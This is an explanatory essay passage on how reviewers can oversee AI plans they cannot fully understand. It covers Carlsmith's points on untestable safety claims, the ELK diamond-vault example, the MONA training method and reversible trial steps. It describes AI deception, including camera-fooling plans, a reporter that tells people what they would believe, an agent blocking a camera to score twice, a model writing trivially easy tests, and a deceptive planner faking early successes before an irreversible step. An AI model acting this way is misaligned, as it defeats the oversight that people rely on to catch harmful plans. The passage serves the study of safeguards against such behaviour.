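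Carlsmith's distinction seems right, and it explains how Yudkowsky and Christiano can both be partly right. Researchers can test the claim that a new training method makes a model more accurate by running the method and measuring the accuracy. But no experiment on today's models can test the claim that a much more capable future model will never turn against people, and a reviewer's failure to find an objection is weak evidence for it. Carlsmith also treats an AI that deliberately does misleading research as a separate danger, because the usual checks for honest mistakes may not catch it.

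### The diamond in the vault

A planner may know about a flaw that its reviewers cannot see. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes this problem using an imagined AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose a sequence whose predicted images look fine.

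But the images could look fine because a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Suppose the AI considers 10,000 plans, of which 9,800 visibly lose the diamond, 100 protect it, and 100 lose it but hide the loss from the camera. Reviewers who reject every visible failure are left with 200 plans, half of which lose the diamond. A stronger search raises that share if it finds more ways to hide the loss than to protect the diamond.

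An AI that can predict the images may well have worked out that the diamond is gone. The researchers therefore want to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the AI's internal information. People can train it on cases where they know the answer. The difficulty is that two very different reporters would do equally well:

- One translates what the AI knows into an answer.
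- The other works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and gives that answer.

The two reporters give different answers only when the camera has fooled people. People cannot supply correct answers for those cases, so both reporters could get every training question right. The report considers many ways to favour the honest reporter, but none works reliably in the worst case.

Even a perfect reporter can reveal only what the planner knows. A planner that had never considered how walkers respond to a swaying deck would honestly have said that the Millennium Bridge was safe.

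### Rewarding approval instead of results

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a training method meant to stop an AI from learning deceptive plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested it at Google DeepMind in *MONA* (2025). Reinforcement learning usually trains a system to choose actions that lead to the highest total reward, including rewards many steps later. A system can therefore learn to do something now that makes cheating possible later, even if no person understands the connection.

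MONA trains a system to maximize only the immediate reward for each step plus a score for how useful an overseer expects the step to be. The overseer can think far ahead but must not base the score on what happened after the system acted.

In one of the tests, a simulated agent moves blocks around a grid while a camera watches. It is supposed to score with one block, but by blocking the camera it can score twice. With one point per score and invented approval scores, its first move might look like this:

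| First move | Reward later | Approval in advance | Total in ordinary training | Total with MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block towards the goal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block the camera | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Unlike ordinary training, which favours blocking the camera, MONA favours the honest move. The overseer only needs to see no reason to reward blocking the camera, even if they don't recognise the trick.

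Farquhar and colleagues also had a language model write tests for a program and then write the program. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivially easy tests. With MONA, it scored lower on the reward used in training but much better on a separate set of good tests. The experiments were small, and those with language models had only two steps.

An AI trained with MONA misses good plans that its overseer cannot appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would not have rewarded it. Urania's detectors would have had the same problem if Adhikari had needed to approve each step in advance. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because the dangers from them are limited. They developed it for future systems whose strategies people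 may not understand.

MONA also does not catch failures that the overseer cannot foresee. Suppose an AI proposes the fast pump, the overseer scores it 1, and the tank overflows. If someone scored the overflow as −10, ordinary training would teach the AI to avoid that pump. Under MONA, the choice would still score 1, because the overflow came later. People can study the accident and judge the next pump differently. But if they routinely adjust their approval to match results, the AI again has a reason to make the results look good. Farquhar and colleagues found that cheating over several steps could return when approval depended on outcomes.

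MONA does not remove other kinds of cheating either. A single step can still deceive the overseer, and the AI still has an incentive to make its proposals sound better than they are. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend combining MONA with methods that help people judge individual steps.

### Predictions and reversible steps

Reviewers who cannot understand a plan can still ask for predictions they can check along the way. For example, before anyone rebuilt LIGO, physicists could build a small version of Urania's supernova design and see whether the amplification appeared at the predicted strength and shrank with heavier mirrors.

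Such a prediction is useful only if it would probably fail when the plan is wrong. Suppose reviewers give a plan's explanation a 50% chance of being right, and a right explanation makes a successful prediction 95% of the time. If a wrong explanation would succeed only 5% of the time, a success raises their confidence to 95%. If the prediction is so vague that a wrong explanation would succeed 80% of the time, their confidence rises only to

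0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

Reviewers should choose some of the predictions themselves, because a planner that wants approval can offer easy ones.

The planner can also put reversible steps first, so that if a prediction fails, the plan can be stopped before it does lasting damage. An agent clearing a shared drive could move the old files to a separate folder for a month before deleting them. This uses some extra storage, but it lets people discover a mistake that no reviewer could have found in the plan.

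Early steps may reveal little about later ones, as with any trial that is too small or too short. The problem is worse if the planner is deceptive. While waiting for an irreversible step, it would make its early predictions come true just as an honest planner would, so even a hundred successes would not help reviewers tell the two apart.

Some plans have no reversible first step. Nobody can recall a self-spreading organism after releasing it, so even a small trial could be permanent. If reviewers cannot rule out a catastrophe, they can reject the plan and ask for a slower one that they can test in parts, though they will sometimes reject a plan that would have worked.
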